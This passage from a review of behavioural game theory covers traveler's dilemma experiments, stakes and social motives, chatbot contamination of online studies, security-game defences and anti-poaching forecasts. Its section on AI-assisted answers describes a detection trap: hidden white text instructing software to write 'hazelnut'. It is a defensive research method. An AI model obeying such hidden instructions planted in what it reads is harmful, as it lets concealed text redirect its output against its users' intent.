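Students may depart from equilibrium only because they don't know the theory. Becker, Carter and Naeve (2005), in *Experts Playing the Traveler's Dilemma*, tested this on members of the Game Theory Society, who presumably know it. The blogger Adam Nash (2007), in *The Travelers Dilemma*, reports that 51 members played for real money. Players claim between 2 and 100 dollars, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma* describes the same version. Each entrant submitted a strategy and a forecast of the others' average strategy.

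Very few of these experts expected the equilibrium and played it. A player who expects high claims should also claim a high amount, so most of the experts had a good reason to ignore the equilibrium. However, about a fifth claimed 100, which is not the best response to any belief. They may have wanted both players to do well, or they may not have cared about a dollar or two.

Expertise made more difference in the guessing game, where most people trained in the field guessed at or near equilibrium. The share of people who play equilibrium therefore depends on both the people and the game. A forecaster can't assume that experts will play it, because even professionals who come close to equilibrium in their own sport don't reliably do so in the laboratory.

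Online samples are more varied than student samples, but they are not random samples of the public. Zhu and colleagues recruited people aged 18 to 86, with a median age of 37, who had all completed at least 100 earlier tasks on Prolific. The incentives were weak. Because the bonus depended on only one of 20 games, giving up 10 points in a game cost a player half a cent on average. Goeree and Holt's students, by comparison, earned about $35 in two hours.

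Laury and Holt's experiments and the centipede game suggest that higher stakes reduce noise less than a logit model with a fixed precision λ predicts, if they reduce it at all. So the fitted λ is probably not too low for more important decisions, as it would be if people had chosen carelessly because little was at stake.

Differences in people and stakes mainly make the fitted numbers, such as λ, τ and the share of players at each level, less reliable. Predictions of where guesses will cluster are less affected, and they held for both students and newspaper readers.

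### Money and what players want

Experimenters control how much money each outcome pays, but game theory is about utility, which is how much a player values the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects, suppose each player values a dollar for the other at *a* times a dollar of their own. The payoffs then become:

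| Player's choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3*a* | 5*a* |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + *a* |

Cooperating is better than defecting against a defector if *a* is above 1/4, and against a cooperator if *a* is above 2/3. When *a* is above 2/3 for both players, cooperation is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only Nash equilibrium. An experimenter who sees people cooperate can therefore reject the joint assumption that players are selfish and play an equilibrium, but can't tell from this game alone which of the two parts is wrong.

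The same problem affects estimates of how many steps players reason. Asking for 20 shekels in the 11–20 money request game guarantees 20, while asking for 17 pays either 17 or 37. Someone who can reason several steps but dislikes risk may ask for 20 and look like a level-0 player. Only 6% of players asked for 20, so this can't have distorted the results much, but it could matter more in a game where the safe action is popular.

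Some games largely avoid the problem. Nagel's guessing game has a single fixed prize, so everyone who wants to win should maximise their chance of winning, however much they dislike risk. Nor can anyone increase the total prize money by being generous. Limited reasoning and mistaken beliefs therefore explain the guesses much better than caution or altruism do.

Risk aversion can't explain why 96% of Row players chose Top in matching pennies with the 320-cent prize. Column always receives either 40 or 80 cents, so whatever Column's attitude to risk, the two actions are equally attractive exactly when Row plays each of hers half the time. Row's equilibrium probability therefore stays at 50%. Goeree and Holt had already shown that dislike of inequality can't explain the result either.

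Experimenters can also pay in lottery tickets, with each point adding to the chance of winning one fixed prize. If people follow expected utility theory, a 60% chance is worth twice as much as a 30% chance, so risk aversion doesn't affect their choices. But people don't always follow that theory, and lottery tickets don't remove concern for the other player.

In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca tested whether concern for others affects claims by changing each player's bonus and penalty separately. The effect on claims of changing both players' amounts was explained entirely by the change in a player's own amount. When a player's own amount was low, raising the other player's amount reduced claims. Concern for the other player should have raised them, since undercutting someone hurts them more when their penalty is larger. The result is consistent with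 players expecting the other to claim less, but also with players wanting to beat the other.

In other games, social motives matter. Altruism seems to explain some of the passing in McKelvey and Palfrey's centipede game, and *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) reports that fairness also motivated players in a new online centipede experiment.

Evidence of limited reasoning is therefore stronger in guessing games and matching pennies than in bargaining, the prisoner's dilemma or the centipede game. A model based on the wrong explanation of people's choices may still predict well in similar games, but it is likely to fail when the circumstances change. For example, if a computer replaces the opponent, people who cooperated out of kindness have no reason to continue, but people who cooperated by mistake may well keep cooperating.

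### AI-assisted answers

Estimates of how many online participants use language models vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected that under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used AI for at least one written answer. When they asked Prolific users not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. Each version of the survey had only about 50 respondents, and they could not confirm their suspicions.

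Data quality depends on a study's safeguards as well as its platform. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, describe a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, though some may have had innocent reasons. In the main study, which blocked copying and pasting and included other checks, 4.7% tried to copy or paste. Another 1.6% included the word "hazelnut" in an answer, following an instruction in white text that people couldn't see but software could read. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026) concludes that such submissions are rare overall but are routinely approved.

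These figures don't transfer easily to games. Most come from written answers, whereas a player in a matrix game only clicks on a row, leaving no text to inspect. The 2026 centipede experiment relied partly on a comprehension test to keep out bots, but Xu and Malkin note that language models arguably pass such tests more easily than people do. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, but according to its limitations section, a player who consults a chatbot on a second device is much harder to detect.

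AI can affect play even when nobody uses it. Rilla and colleagues point out that people may change how much they cooperate or trust if they suspect their partner is a language model or is using one. The predictions of behavioural models depend on what players believe about their opponents, so these suspicions could change behaviour without changing how far people reason.

The ten experiments pooled by Wright and Leyton-Brown, and Fudenberg and Liang's online games, all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so players' use of AI is mainly a concern for more recent data. Zhu and colleagues collected theirs in December 2023 and April 2024. They required players to pass a comprehension quiz, but their methods section mentions no screening for AI use. Players had little reason to consult a chatbot for an average gain of half a cent, though some might have used one to finish faster. AI agents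 that can complete a whole study in a web browser were not yet widely available. Manning and Horton ran their games later still, after tuning their forecasts with GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024.

If chatbots made 10% of the choices in Zhu and colleagues' games, and their shares for each action differed from people's by 30 percentage points, the recorded shares would be off by 3 points. That is a squared error of about 0.001, or roughly one percentage point of completeness measured by squared error. Contamination on this scale could not explain why Nash equilibrium predicts so much worse than noisy level-1 reasoning, but it could change the order of models that are only a point apart.

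The risk is greater when researchers use such data to test how well language models predict people, as Manning and Horton did, and as Shapira and colleagues did. If some of the "human" choices came from language models, another language model may predict those choices unusually well and so appear better at predicting people than it is.

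## Whether acting on imperfect predictions beats classical methods

A forecast of human play can be worth acting on even when some of its details are wrong. Suppose a defender has one guard to protect two targets from a thief, who can attack only one. The targets are worth 4 and 1 to the thief, the defender loses whatever the thief gains, and an attack on the guarded target gains nothing. The thief knows how often the guard stands at each target, but not where the guard is today.

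If the guard spends 80% of the time at the valuable target, the thief gains 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 on average by attacking it and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 by attacking the other. The defender loses 0.8 on average whatever the thief does, and no other plan guarantees a smaller average loss. This is the classical solution, which doesn't require predicting what the thief will do.

Suppose the thief follows the logit rule with λ = 1. If the guard spends 93% of the time at the valuable target, attacking it yields 0.28 on average, while attacking the less valuable one yields 0.93. A perfectly rational thief would always attack the less valuable target. The noisy thief attacks the valuable one 34% of the time and usually meets the guard there. The defender's average loss falls to 0.34 × 0.28 + 0.66 × 0.93 = 0.71, which is about as low as any plan can make it against this thief.

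The 93% plan loses less than 0.8 as long as the true λ is below about 2.1, so the defender's estimate of λ can be off by a factor of two. But against a perfectly rational thief, the plan loses 0.93. The defender is risking 0.13 to gain 0.09, and whether that is sensible depends on how reliable the forecast is.

### What a forecast is worth

In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong defined the economic value of a theory as how much more a player would have earned by best responding to its forecast than participants earned on average. They calculated this value for five data sets, each time estimating τ from the other four. The upper limit is what a player would have gained by knowing people's actual choices and best responding to them.

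| Data set | Average earnings | Gain from cognitive hierarchy | Gain from Nash equilibrium | Gain from clairvoyance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 195 | 13 | 5 | 48 |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 586 | 55 | 30 | 78 |
| Costa-Gomes and others | 264 | 22 | 15 | 42 |
| Games with mixed equilibria | 328 | 132 | −17 | 380 |
| Market entry | 118 | 10 | 2 | 58 |

The cognitive hierarchy model captured between 17% and 71% of the possible gain, and Nash equilibrium between −4% and 39%. Following the hierarchy model's advice would have raised a player's earnings by 7 to 9% in four of the data sets and by 40% in the games with mixed equilibria. If participants had been playing an equilibrium, they would already have been earning as much as they could, so advice from Nash's theory would have added nothing and advice from the hierarchy model would have reduced their earnings.

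Equally accurate forecasts can differ in economic value. In the market-entry games, the two theories forecast people's choices about equally well, but the hierarchy's advice was worth five times as much. A more accurate forecast makes money only if it changes which action looks best. The calculation assumes that only one player uses the forecast, because if everyone used it, they would no longer behave as it predicts.

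Researchers can also use a model of behaviour to work out what players want. An auction designer, for example, needs to know how much bidders value the goods, and economists usually infer this from the bids by assuming equilibrium. In *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023) tested such inferences where they already knew the true values. Participants played three-action games. The researchers treated every payoff as some units of a good, all with the same value, plus a payment. If a unit is worth 4, for instance, two units and a payment of −3 make a payoff of 5, and players saw only the 5. The researchers then estimated the value of a unit from the players' choices, as if they did not know it.

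Nash equilibrium gave the worst estimates as well as the worst forecasts, and quantal response equilibrium could also be very inaccurate. The best estimates came from a quantal cognitive hierarchy whose level-0 players follow noisy versions of Wright and Leyton-Brown's four simple rules. Most of the improvement came from the description of level-0 players, and quantal response equilibrium also improved when Chui and colleagues added such players to it. Level-0 players who choose uniformly ignore the payoffs, so their choices contain no information about what the good is worth.

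### Guards and treasures

The most thorough tests of acting on a behavioural forecast use security games, in which a defender commits to a random allocation of guards and an attacker then picks a target. Software that solves such games has helped US agencies schedule police patrols at Los Angeles airport and assign air marshals to flights. Early versions assumed that attackers always choose the target with the highest expected payoff.

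Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues ran experiments in which people played the attacker, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), and extended the work in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). Players of their online game, "The Guards and the Treasure", choose one of eight gates, modelled on the airport's eight terminals. A guard stands behind each of three gates. For each gate, the player sees the probability that it is guarded, the reward for choosing it if it is unguarded and the penalty if it is guarded.

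Attackers see the defender's plan, so they don't need to guess what she is thinking. Yang and colleagues therefore left out levels of reasoning and modelled only the noise in attackers' choices. They assumed that attackers follow the logit rule and calculated the allocation of guards with the highest expected payoff against them. This defence did better than COBRA, until then the most successful method against people. COBRA assumes that an attacker may pick any target almost as good for him as the best one, and it prepares for the choice that would be worst for the defender. A variant of Yang and colleagues' method, which assumed that attackers are especially drawn to the least guarded target, did better still in some situations.

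### MATCH, a defence without a model

In the example with the thief, the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, so the thief's mistakes cannot hurt a defender who follows the classical plan. In most security games, an attacker's mistakes can hurt such a defender. Suppose an attacker expects to gain 2.0 from target A and 1.9 from target B, while the defender loses 1 if A is attacked and 5 if B is attacked. The classical plan assumes the attacker will choose A. If the attacker misjudges this small difference and chooses B, the defender loses 5 instead of 1.

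*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed a method called MATCH that guards against this without forecasting how often attackers err. It picks the plan that is best against a rational attacker, provided that no mistake by the attacker lowers the defender's payoff by more than β times as much as it lowers the attacker's own. With β = 1, an attack on B in the example could leave the defender at most 0.1 worse off than an attack on A, so she would have to move guards towards B. With β = 0 the method gives the best worst-case guarantee, and with a very large β it gives the classical plan. MATCH protects the defender against the attacker's mistakes but does not try to profit from them. In the example with the thief, it would choose the 80% plan for every β.

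Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response defence on 104 sets of payoffs; earlier studies had used at most ten. The 363 participants played 8,823 games. In the 100 new sets, MATCH did significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. The researchers set MATCH's β to 1, but took the quantal response defence's λ from earlier data on the same kind of game.

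The quantal response forecasts were poor, and a statistical test rejected them in 83 of the 100 sets. If a model wrongly implies that attackers will ignore a target, a defender who relies on it leaves the target almost unguarded and suffers when it is attacked. Pita and colleagues then re-estimated λ separately for 15 sets of payoffs and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, so a λ from one set would have been of little use in another. With the new values, MATCH still won in 8 sets, and the other 7 showed no clear difference. But all 15 came from the 42 sets that MATCH had won. Some of those wins were probably luck, so MATCH would have done less well in a repeat even with the old λ. The retest therefore does not show how much a better λ helps. The statistical test also rejected the re-estimated forecasts in all 15 sets, which suggests that the formula was at fault and not just the value of λ.

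### Replacing expected value with what people see

A year later, two of the researchers behind MATCH helped to show that a better model could beat it. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (2013), kept the logit rule but doubted that people multiply probabilities by payoffs. In their model, subjective utility quantal response, each target has a score that simply adds up what the attacker sees on the screen:

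score = −9.85 × probability of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is a negative number, and the score replaces expected payoff in the logit rule. The weights come from 33 people who played ten games. With these weights, raising protection by ten percentage points deters an attacker as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points.

Suppose one gate has a guard 59% of the time and a reward of 8, another has a guard 30% of the time and a reward of 3, and the penalty is −3 at both. The first has the higher expected payoff, 1.51 against 1.20, so ordinary quantal response with λ = 0.76 predicts that people will choose it 1.3 times as often as the second. The new model gives the gates scores of −3.30 and −2.30, so it predicts that people will choose the second 2.7 times as often as the first. People who dislike the risk of being caught, or who find adding easier than multiplying,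 might well choose as the new model predicts.

On 100 sets of payoffs from the earlier experiments, the new model's forecasts passed a statistical test in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. Pita and colleagues had put the figure for quantal response at 17%. The new model still failed about half the time, so it is far from a full account of how attackers choose. Adding the defender's own reward and penalty to the score lowered its pass rate to 44%, probably because of overfitting.

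The new model's predictions were good enough to act on. Nguyen and colleagues had 547 people play 11,102 games, and compared defences two at a time on 22 sets of payoffs. The table counts the sets in which one defence did significantly better than the other. In every row except the first, the defence under test uses the new model.

| Defence under test | Rival | Attackers | Won | Unclear | Lost |
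|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quantal response | MATCH | Online, 8 targets | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| New model | MATCH | Online, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| New model | MATCH with the new score and a tuned β | Online, 8 targets | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| New model | MATCH | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| New model | Classical plan | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| New model, old weights | MATCH | Online, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
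| New model, new weights | MATCH | Online, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Most of the gain came from the better forecast, and little came from the choice between modelling attackers and guarding against their errors. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version of MATCH that used the same score and relied on the model to choose β. This version did nearly as well as the model, with three wins to the model's five, but it was no longer model-free.

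The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They came closer to maximising their expected payoff than the online players, with a fitted λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. The new model still did better against them than the classical plan in all 22 sets, significantly so in 19, even though its weights came from online players. Its lead over MATCH mostly disappeared, and it had the higher average in exactly half of the sets.

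In the larger games, which had 24 targets and nine guards, the model beat MATCH by eight sets to three with weights from the eight-target games, and by eleven to one with weights re-estimated from 388 choices in the larger games. Modelling therefore looks clearly better than MATCH for a defender who can collect a few hundred observations of attackers' choices in her own setting. The advantage is smaller and less certain if she has to use weights estimated elsewhere.

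The choice of defence matters less often than the counts suggest, because the researchers deliberately picked payoffs for which the rival plans differed. Milind Tambe is an author of all these experiments, so independent confirmation is lacking, though his group has repeatedly overturned its own earlier results. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* (Abbasi, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested a different game, in which online players collected rewards at six metro stations while avoiding two patrolling officers. Of the ten models it compared, those using a weighted sum of features again forecast people's choices significantly better than ordinary quantal response.

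### Attackers who come back

Poachers return to the same park repeatedly, so they face many different patrol plans. *A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a repeated game in which online players acted as poachers. Each player placed a snare in one of a park's 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger. Players saw the probability of a ranger in each cell and what a successful snare would earn them. Each group played five rounds over about two weeks, and an average of 38 people per group finished all five. The defender began with maximin, the plan with the best guaranteed result. From the second round on, she played the best response to a model fitted to the earlier rounds.

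When Kar and colleagues fitted the weighted-sum model to the first round, the weight on the probability of meeting a ranger was positive, as if poachers were drawn to rangers. They proved that the best response to such a model is to put the rangers in fixed places, which would leave 16 cells permanently open to poachers. People had in fact avoided the best-protected cells, but moderate protection did little to deter them. Kar and colleagues therefore added a curve that lets people treat high probabilities as higher than they are and low ones as lower, the opposite of the curve in prospect theory. The weight then turned negative, as expected of people avoiding rangers.

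Even with this correction, every established model tested did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. In one park, the defender's average result was −5.26 with the corrected model and −0.18 with maximin. In another, the model did better than maximin in the third round but needed all five rounds to make up for its early losses. A Bayesian version, on which researchers had built a real anti-poaching system, did worst over the five rounds.

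Kar and colleagues blame the narrow range of the first-round data, not a shortage of it. Players in that round had seen only one plan, and so only a few combinations of protection and reward. A best response to the fitted model moves the rangers and creates combinations that no player has faced, so the defender relies on the model where there is no evidence to support it. The single-round experiments avoided much of this problem because their weights were fitted to data from several plans and sets of payoffs.

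Poachers also adapted. Of those who succeeded in one round, 75% attacked a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who failed. Kar and colleagues built this into a new model, SHARP, in which cells become more attractive if they resemble those where poachers have succeeded. This adjustment has little weight in the early rounds, when players have seen few combinations. SHARP beat the other fitted models in every round after the first. In the park where the corrected model scored −5.26, SHARP scored −0.10 in the second round, only slightly better than maximin, so its main early benefit was avoiding a large loss.

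### Forecasting real poachers

Rangers have maps and patrol records but no table of poachers' payoffs. Nguyen and colleagues (2016) introduced CAPTURE, a model that estimates the chance of an attack in each part of a park from features such as animal density and distance to water. It also allows for snares that rangers miss. CAPTURE retains only the logit formula from quantal response and applies it to a weighted sum of features, much as an ordinary statistical regression would.

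In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 13 years of records from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, which they divided into 2,522 cells of one square kilometre. CAPTURE performed so poorly that they tried decision trees instead. Their system, INTERCEPT, has five trees vote on whether poachers will attack a cell. The table shows forecasts for two years that they kept out of the training data.

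| Model | Warnings that were right, 2014 | Attacked cells with a warning, 2014 | Warnings that were right, 2015 | Attacked cells with a warning, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning for every cell | 3% | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 13% | 63% |
| CAPTURE with earlier patrols only | 8% | 48% | 11% | 57% |
| INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 63% | 41% |

The third row shows the fairer version of CAPTURE for forecasting, since the original uses information about patrols in the period it is predicting. INTERCEPT issued far fewer false alarms, which matters when rangers can visit only part of a park. It also did better at CAPTURE's original task of predicting what rangers would find. INTERCEPT's lead is probably somewhat too large, because Kar and colleagues compared 41 models and appear to have chosen the voting rule based on its results in the test years. They think decision trees did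 better because the records are sparse and unreliable, and because trees can capture effects that a weighted sum cannot, such as a feature that matters only beyond some threshold.

These results are evidence against one family of formulas for poaching data. They provide little evidence about quantal response in games with known payoffs, because CAPTURE never calculates what an attack is worth to a poacher.

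Rangers then spent a month patrolling two areas where INTERCEPT had predicted attacks. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, compared with a historical average of 2.3 a month, and found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares. But 19 of the 25 were signs of trespassing. Excluding trespassing, rangers recorded 6 signs, compared with an average of 2.1. The researchers had also chosen areas that rangers seldom visited, so the historical average may understate past illegal activity. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) calls the trial inconclusive because it had no control group.

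Later trials were better designed. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an overview of the project, describes an eight-month trial in which rangers visited 27 areas that a model had rated as high or low risk. Xu and colleagues consider this trial more convincing than earlier ones, but point out that only 9% of the areas were rated high-risk. They ran their own trials in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, using three levels of risk, and report that the forecasts held up in both. Rangers removed more than 1,000 snares from Srepok in one month.

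The models also improved. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018), in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, trained sets of decision trees that give less weight to reports of "no snares" from places where rangers had hardly walked. For 2016, their best version had a 93% chance of ranking a random cell with recorded poaching above one without, compared with 69% for the best earlier model. However, its inputs included how far rangers walked in each cell during the period it was predicting. This distance helps predict what rangers will record, but it is not known in advance, so Xu and colleagues left it out.

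A successful field trial shows that rangers find more snares where the model predicts them, but not that patrols planned this way reduce poaching in the whole park, since poachers may move to a neighbouring area once patrols increase. Gholami and colleagues report that their patrol planner increased the number of attacks detected by up to 150%, but the model itself predicts these attacks, so the figure is wrong if the model is wrong about where poachers go.

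Xu and colleagues made their patrol plans more cautious by estimating how uncertain each forecast was and favouring places where the predicted risk was high and the uncertainty low. On historical data, this raised the number of snares detected by an average of 30%.

### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

A player can build caution into the plan more directly by limiting the possible loss from a wrong forecast. Restricted Nash response, a method from computer poker research, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. Setting *p* = 0 gives the classical plan, and setting *p* = 1 gives a best response to the model.

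In the thief example, the guard spends 80% of the time at the valuable target until *p* reaches 0.4, because a small chance that the model is right does not justify the risk. At *p* = 0.5, the guard spends 84% of the time there. The table shows the defender's average loss.

| Time at the valuable target | True λ = 1 | True λ = 2 | True λ = 3 | Perfectly rational thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (*p* = 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
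| 84% (*p* = 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 93% (*p* = 1) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

If the model is right, the compromise achieves more than half of the possible saving. It raises the worst-case loss by less than a third as much as the 93% plan does, and it beats the classical plan for any λ below about 6.9. So a defender who is unsure of her model usually has a better option than trusting it fully or ignoring it.

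The trade-off is often this favourable in larger games too. Researchers call the added risk exploitability, which is how much more a perfect opponent could win than in equilibrium. According to *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), varying *p* gives the best available combinations of gain and exploitability against a fixed model of the opponent. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) tested one flawed opponent in Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game, and found that *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the possible gain at 6% of the exploitability.

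Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a different safeguard for repeated games, in which a player risks no more than she has already gained from her opponent's mistakes. The rule is safe but can be very restrictive. In the thief example, the defender could never leave the 80% plan, because she loses exactly 0.8 from either attack and so never gains anything to risk.

Li and Huang instead set a fixed limit on the expected loss per hand. Their program records how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations. It treats a departure from equilibrium as real only when the statistical evidence puts the action's frequency more than ten percentage points from equilibrium, and then assumes the smallest departure consistent with that evidence. It computes restricted responses for several values of *p* and, before playing, discards any whose expected loss to a perfect opponent exceeds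 the limit. A wrong model can therefore reduce the program's profit, but cannot push its expected loss above the limit.

Against 24 scripted opponents in Leduc hold'em, the program eventually gained 6.2 times as much per hand as a method that waits for strong evidence before exploiting its opponent. Another method used the same estimates but alternated at random between equilibrium play and a full best response, and its worst-case loss was 13.6 times the limit. The program stayed within the limit in all 36,000 hands that Li and Huang checked across three games.

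In a larger version of the game, short matches seldom gave the program enough evidence to depart from equilibrium play. Li and Huang tested the program against other computer programs. Against people, this would be a serious drawback, because they may change their behaviour before the program has enough evidence. The guarantee also requires calculating the worst case exactly, which is feasible in small games with known payoffs. A park ranger could limit how far patrols depart from a cautious plan, but could not calculate the worst case this way without knowing how much each attack would benefit the poacher and harm the park.
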